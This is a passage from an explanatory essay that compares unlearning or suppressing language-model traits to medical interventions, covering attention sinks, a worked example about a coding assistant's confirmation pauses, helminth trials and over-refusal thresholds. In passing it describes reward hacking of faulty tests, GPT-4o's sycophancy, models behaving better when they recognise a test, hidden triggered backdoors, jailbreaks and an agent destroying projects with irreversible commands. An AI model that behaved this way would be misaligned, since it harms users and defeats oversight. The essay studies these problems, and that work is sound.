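| MPT-7B | 15.0 | 460 |
| Pythia-12B | 12.1 | 21.6 |
| Falcon-7B | 12.1 | 17.9 |

Dropping the tokens broke the first two models. The other two got worse but kept working, so the common claim that removing the sink breaks a model is too general. In a separate test on Llama-2-13B, dropping the tokens raised perplexity from 5.4 to 5,158, but replacing them with four line breaks kept it at 5.6. The model depended on having tokens in those positions, and their meaning hardly mattered.

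Suppose the first token scores 5 and three others score 0. The formula gives the first token a weight of e⁵/(e⁵ + 3), or 98%, and the others about 0.7% each. Without the first token, the others get 33% each, about 50 times as much as before, although none of them has become more relevant.

The first token's contribution is usually very small, so a head that attends to it adds almost nothing and is effectively switched off. Barbero and colleagues examined a head in Gemma 7B that responds when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the first token. They argue that switching heads off this way stops information from mixing too much as it passes through many layers. When they changed one word of a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the network if they had removed the first token. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually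 Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), researchers still disagree about whether the sink is an empty position or a place where the model stores information for later.

If the sink's purpose is to switch heads off, a model with a proper switch shouldn't need one. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, built one by multiplying each head's output by a gate,

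gate = 1 / (1 + e^(−**g** · **a**)),

where **a** is the list of activations for the current token and **g** is a list of learned weights. The gate lies between 0 and 1, and at 0 the head contributes nothing. In the version that worked best, every number in a head's output had its own gate. They trained models with 15 billion weights from scratch, with and without gates. The first token's share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. Perplexity also improved, from 6.03 to 5.76, and the MMLU score rose from 58.8 to 60.8.

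The replacement has to do the same job as the original. When the researchers used gates that didn't depend on the input, the first token still received 36.4% of the attention. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) likewise found that only gates that responded to the current context removed attention sinks.

Attention sinks occur alongside extremely large activations, which make models harder to compress. In a later experiment, reported in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) capped these activations while training models with 2 billion weights, some with gates as a replacement and some without. Training failed at a cap of 100 in models without gates, but even a cap of 10 raised the final loss by only 0.003 in models with them.

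All of these models had gates from the start. Adding gates to a finished model is harder, and *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) warns that doing so by fine-tuning may disrupt what the model has learned.

Not every sink is useful. Some models that read images also attend heavily to a few meaningless patches of the picture. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports that removing these sinks left the output unchanged in most of the models that had them, though not in Gemma-4. Most of their attention shifted to the sink in the text, so the models could still switch attention heads off. Two patterns that look alike can therefore differ in whether the model depends on them, and only removing them shows whether it does.

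Developers should work in the same order when the behavior is visible. For example, before weakening Claude's default of saying that it lacks information, a developer would want the model to have another way to recognize names it doesn't know.

### Testing before removal

Since no method guarantees a clean removal, developers need to find the damage before users do. Xu and colleagues propose that unlearning should pass only if the target is gone, useful abilities remain and little else has changed. The model has to meet a preset limit on every test, under all the chosen conditions and again at later times. If any test is skipped, the claim that unlearning succeeded is unsupported. The proposal doesn't specify what to test, but considering the hidden functions a trait might serve can help developers decide.

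A hypothetical coding assistant stops to ask for confirmation in 20% of its sessions. Users complain, and the developer wants to train the habit out.

The developer first lists what the pauses might do, which could be to prevent commands that can't be undone, catch misunderstood instructions, or do nothing at all. The first possibility is the most serious, so the developer sets a limit for it in minutes of users' time. A pause takes one minute, while redoing a destroyed project takes a working day, or 480 minutes. A wrong command could destroy a project in 40 of every 10,000 sessions. The change passes if it saves more time than it wastes.

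Next, the developer suppresses the habit in two copies of the model, using a different method for each, and trains a third copy for just as long on unrelated examples. A loss that appears in both suppressed copies but not in the third probably comes from losing the habit rather than from either method.

Tests on ordinary sessions can easily miss the damage. Suppose the original model destroys a project in 5% of dangerous sessions and a suppressed copy does so in 30%. Dangerous sessions are so rare that the copy destroys a project in only 0.12% of all sessions, so a test of 1,000 random sessions has a 30% chance of showing no accidents. The developer therefore writes 300 dangerous sessions, made as realistic as possible in case the model behaves better when it recognizes a test. An automated search for unexpected failures is also worthwhile, because the list of the trait's possible functions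 is bound to be incomplete.

The second column of figures shows what happens with both methods of suppression. The third copy does about as well as the original.

| | Original | Pauses suppressed | Replacement first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions with a pause | 20% | 1% | 3% |
| Coding score | 71.0 | 70.8 | 70.9 |
| Harmful requests refused | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Projects destroyed in 300 dangerous sessions | 15 | 90 | 18 |

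The coding score and the refusals barely change, which is why safety behavior needs separate tests.

Suppression avoids 1,900 pauses and saves 1,900 minutes over 10,000 ordinary sessions. But in the 40 dangerous sessions, the model destroys 12 projects instead of 2, which wastes 4,800 minutes, so the change fails.

The developer then trains the model to pause before commands that can't be undone, and only afterwards suppresses the other pauses. This version saves 1,700 minutes. It destroyed projects in 6% of the dangerous sessions instead of 5%, an increase that would waste about 190 minutes. With only 300 sessions, the true increase could be as large as 4.6 percentage points, which would waste about 900 minutes. The change passes because that is still less than the time it saves.

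A few months later the developer fine-tunes the model on 5,000 examples of a new programming language, none of them related to pausing, and repeats the tests. The model still pauses in 3% of sessions, but it now destroys 54 projects in the 300 dangerous sessions, or 18%. That wastes about 2,500 minutes per 10,000 sessions, more than the change saves. The developer adds some of the earlier examples about irreversible commands to the new data, trains again from the version that passed, and repeats the tests before release.

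## How far the medical comparison holds

Doctors ask what a fever is for because natural selection shaped the body's responses. Gradient descent also produces traits that nobody designed, so one can ask the same question about a model's habits. But the two processes keep traits for different reasons, and a trait's survival through training is weaker evidence that it is useful than survival through evolution.

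### Selection and gradient descent

The mathematics of the two is surprisingly similar. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes one step of either process as

change = **M** **f** + **b** + **ξ**.

Here **f** lists how much performance would improve if each trait, or each weight, increased slightly. **M** determines how far each one moves in response, **b** covers other influences such as momentum, and **ξ** is random noise. In a population, **M** describes how much each trait varies and which traits vary together, while in plain gradient descent it is just a step size.

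Other work connects evolution and gradient descent more directly. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020) showed that mutation and selection on a network's weights amount, on average, to gradient descent when the mutations are small. *Direct From Darwin* (2026) cites a similar result for a standard model from population genetics. These results concern how traits change, so they can't establish whether a particular trait is useful.

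Frank's formula helps explain how a useless trait can spread. Suppose longer legs help an animal and longer arms don't, but the same genes lengthen both. Selection for longer legs will then lengthen the arms too. In a network, training that rewards one behavior can likewise strengthen a second that has no use, just as unlearning one text can damage another whose gradient overlaps with it.

Chance also plays a different role in training than in biological evolution. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) counts gradient descent as a form of selection but notes the objection that its variation isn't random, because the gradient biases it. This bias should make harmful accidents less likely than they are with mutation.

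Gradient descent is worse than natural selection at removing parts that do nothing. Tissue takes energy to build and maintain, so selection tends to eliminate a useless organ. A leftover circuit that no longer affects a model's output doesn't raise the loss, so training puts little pressure on it. Many developers add a small penalty on large weights, but this pressure is weaker than the energy demands on living tissue.

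### Where a model's trait came from

Some of a model's habits come from pretraining, where they helped it predict text. A model trained on millions of polite evasions will be good at producing them, whether or not they are useful in an assistant. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on which traits training should favor, pretraining still substantially influences how models behave after reinforcement learning. Many models finish that training without cheating in ways that would have earned more reward, apparently because they never tried them.

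Other habits earned reward by mistake. One example in the essay is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from another model. If some tests contain errors, an agent that only tries to write correct code will lose reward on them, and training will favor an agent that passes them anyway. Other habits are by-products, like the longer arms.

A developer can often tell these origins apart by testing saved versions of the model from different stages of training. A habit that was present before reinforcement learning probably came from the training text. If the habit grew during reinforcement learning, the developer can check whether answers with it scored higher than answers without it. If they didn't, the habit may be a by-product, or it may have helped in a way the check missed.

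None of this settles whether to remove the habit, because a habit left over from pretraining may share structure with a valuable skill, and one that began as a by-product may have since become useful.

### Whose benefit

A bodily defense benefits the patient's genes, even when it makes the patient miserable. In a model, the training objective takes the place of the genes. That objective may differ from what the developer wants, which may differ from what is good for the user.

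The forum post *The alignment problem is upstream of the model* gives the example of an April 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that flattered users excessively. People who tested it came back more often, and OpenAI released it. The flattery's function was to keep people using the product, which is no reason for a user to want it.

Natural selection partly serves a patient's interests, since people who die young leave few children. Training a model on a reward isn't guaranteed to serve its users' interests even that much. But a developer can read the reward function, while biologists have to infer what dangers our ancestors faced.

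Even a developer who knows that a habit earned reward may not know what drives it. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to the essay on selection, notes that very different motives can produce the same behavior in training. An agent might exploit faulty tests because it seeks reward wherever it can, or because it picked up a narrow habit about tests. Training against the exploit may be enough to cure the narrow habit, but a general pursuit of reward would probably show up somewhere else.

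### The trouble with plausible stories

Spandrels are the roughly triangular spaces left over when a builder sets a dome on rounded arches. The mosaics in the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice fit so well that a visitor might think the architect made the spaces for them. In *The spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian paradigm* (1979), the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin accused their colleagues of making this mistake about organisms. They argued that biologists broke an animal into separate traits, proposed a use for each, and explained any trait that looked imperfect as a compromise with some other use. If one explanation failed, biologists could propose another, so nothing counted against the assumption that the trait had a use.

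The paper provoked a long argument, partly about its tone. Queller (1995), in *The Spaniels of St. Marx and the Panglossian Paradox*, called it highly influential but criticized its rhetoric. Its warning about untested stories still holds, and applies to models at least as well as to animals. It is easy to think of a protective use for almost any annoying habit. For example, flattery might keep a distressed user talking until the model can suggest help. That story is invented, but it sounds about as plausible as the idea that frustration makes a model stop and think, for which Anthropic has some experimental evidence.

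### Worms as medicine

The idea that losing parasitic worms causes bowel disease was plausible enough to be tested in patients before it failed. Ulcerative colitis and Crohn's disease, in which the immune system inflames the gut, are most common in rich countries and uncommon where many people have worms. Worms calm the immune system, presumably to survive in their host, and they prevent or improve colitis in animals. This suggested that people's immune systems might have come to rely on worms, and that removing the worms might have caused disease. Researchers tried putting worms back, mostly by having patients drink pig whipworm eggs, a species that doesn't normally live long in people.

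Early results were encouraging. In a study without a placebo group, 72% of 29 Crohn's patients went into remission. Summers and colleagues then ran a randomized trial in 54 people with colitis, reported in *Trichuris suis therapy for active ulcerative colitis* (2005). Of the 30 patients given the eggs, 13 improved (about 43%), compared with 4 of the 24 given placebo (17%). The difference in full remission was not significant.

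The larger trials that followed found no benefit. The table includes figures collected in *Trichuris suis ova in inflammatory bowel disease* (Zhou, Tang and Wang, 2026).

| Trial | Patients | Eggs every two weeks | Outcome | Eggs | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colitis, US, 2005 | 54 | 2,500 | Improved at 12 weeks | 43.3% | 16.7% |
| Crohn's, US | 250 | 7,500 | Improved at 12 weeks | 46.4% | 44.0% |
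| Crohn's, Europe, 2017 | 252 | 250 | Remission at 12 weeks | 38.5% | 42.9% |
| Same trial | | 2,500 | Remission at 12 weeks | 35.2% | 42.9% |
| Same trial | | 7,500 | Remission at 12 weeks | 47.2% | 42.9% |
| Colitis, Denmark, 2024 | 119 | 7,500 | Remission at 24 weeks | 30% | 34% |

Over 40% of Crohn's patients were in remission on placebo, which makes the 72% in the uncontrolled study look much less impressive. The European trial, *A randomised, double-blind, placebo-controlled trial of Trichuris suis ova* (Schölmerich, Fellermann and colleagues, 2017), is the most instructive. Higher doses produced a stronger immune response, so the eggs were affecting the immune system, but patients got no clear benefit.

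The Danish trial by Prosberg, Halkjær and colleagues, *Probiotic Treatment of Ulcerative Colitis with Trichuris suis ova*, is less conclusive. Its confidence interval for the relative chance of remission ran from 0.52 to 1.50, which is consistent with either a useful benefit or a substantial harm. Patients who didn't need steroids had fewer symptoms at week 12, but the effect didn't last, and Zhou and colleagues suspect it was a statistical artifact.

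Hookworm, which does live in people, did a little better in multiple sclerosis. *Hookworm Treatment for Relapsing Multiple Sclerosis* (Tanasescu, Tench and colleagues, 2020) reported 5 relapses among patients given hookworm and 11 among those on placebo. With only about 35 patients in each group, the difference could be chance, and the trial found no significant effect on its main outcome. Here too the treatment changed the immune system, raising the number of regulatory T cells, which restrain immune responses.

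These trials show that a treatment can have a sensible mechanism, support from animal experiments and a measurable biological effect without helping patients. A developer who sees a model's activations change after an intervention should be similarly slow to assume that its behavior has improved. The trials don't prove that losing worms did no harm. Worms might matter mainly in childhood, while the immune system is developing, or the pig whipworm might be the wrong species. But Gould and Lewontin complained about rescuing theories with new stories like these, and each one would have to be tested.

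### Suppressing the immune system

A 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong makes a different medical comparison. It argues that safety training leaves harmful patterns of reasoning in the network and only stops the model from expressing them, which would explain why people can bring a behavior back by rewording a request. The essay likens this to suppressing the immune system, which leaves the body more vulnerable. It proposes training models on text in which a harmful line of reasoning appears together with its recognition and correction, so that one always activates the other. It makes several predictions:

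- When someone tries to get around the safety training of an ordinary model, circuits for seeking power or protecting itself should be highly active and corrective circuits much less so. After the proposed training, both should be active.
- Jailbreaks should work less often on a model trained this way.
- Hidden behaviors that a trigger sets off should be easier to stop, because the trigger should also set off the correction.

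By the essay's own test, its hypothesis is wrong if the activations look the same under both kinds of training. The essay also includes the caveat that an immune system can itself be dangerous. In autoimmune disease it attacks the body, and partial immunity to an infection sometimes makes the next one worse. The essay contains no experiment, so its claims about trained models are only predictions for now.

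The medical half of the argument is too general. *Cytokine storms, evolution and COVID-19* (Alcock and Masters, 2021) reviews attempts to calm the immune system during severe infections. Most did not improve survival, and in a 1996 trial a drug that blocked one inflammatory signal increased deaths from sepsis. But the steroid dexamethasone saved lives among COVID-19 patients who needed oxygen or a ventilator, though it did not help patients with milder disease and may have harmed them. Several of the drugs that failed in sepsis later treated autoimmune diseases, although they also increased the risk of severe infections. Whether suppression helps depends on the patient's illness, as it did with fever and iron.

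The essay's own example also gives some support to removal. It describes how the thymus trains T cells, but part of that training is killing the cells that react too strongly to the body's own tissue, which makes the immune system safer.

Two experiments are similar to the essay's proposal but don't test it. Adding toxic text to a model's training data made it easier to steer the model away from toxicity, but didn't clearly help against deliberate attacks. Training a model to recover partway through a cheating answer nearly eliminated cheating, though on the smaller model ordinary training on honest answers did almost as well.

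### Experiments that no doctor could run

Nobody can rerun human evolution without fever, but researchers can retrain a model while suppressing a particular behavior. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) did this in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* with BERT, an older language model that learns by filling in missing words. During training, some of BERT's attention heads quite suddenly begin to link each word to its grammatical neighbors, such as a verb to its object. Soon afterwards, the model becomes good at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The researchers retrained the model with a term in the loss that penalized or rewarded this kind of attention.

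Penalizing the trait throughout training prevented the model from learning the harder parts of grammar. This is good evidence that the trait has a function, though the penalty also discouraged attention to the words that grammar depends on, so it may have blocked other ways of learning those parts. Rewarding the trait throughout training helped early on and hurt later. Penalizing it for only the first 3,000 steps produced a better model at 100,000 steps than ordinary training did, although the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. A developer who refused on principle to suppress a useful trait would have missed this improvement. Chen and colleagues suggest that the trait competes with another useful strategy, which gets a better start if the trait arrives late.

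Researchers can also work on a single component. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) studied an attention head that lowers the score of a name already repeated in the text, which helps the model pick the other name. Replacing the head's output with its average cut the preference for the right name by 70% in a small model and by 49% in one about six times larger. But the small model still chose correctly 78% of the time, and the larger one 99%. The head had a real function, but the rest of the network could usually choose the right name without it. The researchers also transplanted the head's weights between versions of the model from different stages of training, which is a bit like giving a child an organ from their own adult body.

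Such tests can mislead. Chen and colleagues warn that removing a component from a finished model may do damage only because the component is entangled with others, so it can look essential when it isn't. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found that a common method for finding causes can make it look as if a model uses a distinction between two kinds of input to choose its output when it doesn't. This can happen when the method combines a direction in the model's activations that distinguishes the inputs with a separate direction that affects the output. It is safer to compare how the original and altered models behave on the same inputs, using several methods of removal.

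### One model, millions of users

Despite the advantage in testing, a fault in an altered model can spread faster than a surgical mistake. Surgeons removed spleens one patient at a time, so reports of the first deaths could warn other surgeons. An altered model can reach all its users on the same day, with the same fault in every copy.

Suppose a model has 10 million conversations a day, and a change causes serious harm in one of every 100,000. A test of 10,000 conversations would miss the harm about 90% of the time, and about 100 people would be harmed on the first day. Releasing the change to 1% of users first would reduce that to about one person a day while the developer watched for trouble. The developer can also restore the old model within hours, whereas a surgeon can't put back a spleen. Restoring the old model doesn't work if the weights are open, because people who have downloaded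 the changed version will keep it.

### Which lessons carry over

The medical lessons that transfer best to models are those that don't depend on evolution. A treatment can look safe because the danger was absent, because something else did the same job, or because the study was too small to detect a rare harm. Acting on an early cause can disturb whatever else depends on it. The same is true of models, so these lessons give developers reasonable hypotheses about where unlearning might cause unnoticed damage. Ewald's question about whom a symptom serves is also useful, as long as the possible answers include a badly designed reward.

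Medical arguments that rely on a long history of natural selection transfer poorly to trained models. Specific triggers, which are a sign of a defense in a body, might equally be a sign of a backdoor in a model. Persistence is also weaker evidence of a function, because a useless circuit does so little harm that training may not remove it.

The smoke detector principle applies only partly to trained models. Its arithmetic is sound for any system that must trade false alarms against missed dangers, but a model's threshold depends on the penalties used in training. Suppose training deducts 1 point for refusing a harmless request and 10 for answering a harmful one. The best-scoring model refuses whenever the chance of harm is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. If a harmful answer is really 100 times as bad as a needless refusal, the threshold should be about 1%, and if a harmful answer is only twice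 as bad, it should be about 33%. Frequent refusals of harmless requests might therefore reflect a well-tuned defense or a badly chosen penalty.

A developer can't use the rate at which patients come to harm after losing a spleen or taking a fever drug to estimate how often removing a behavior from a model will go wrong.
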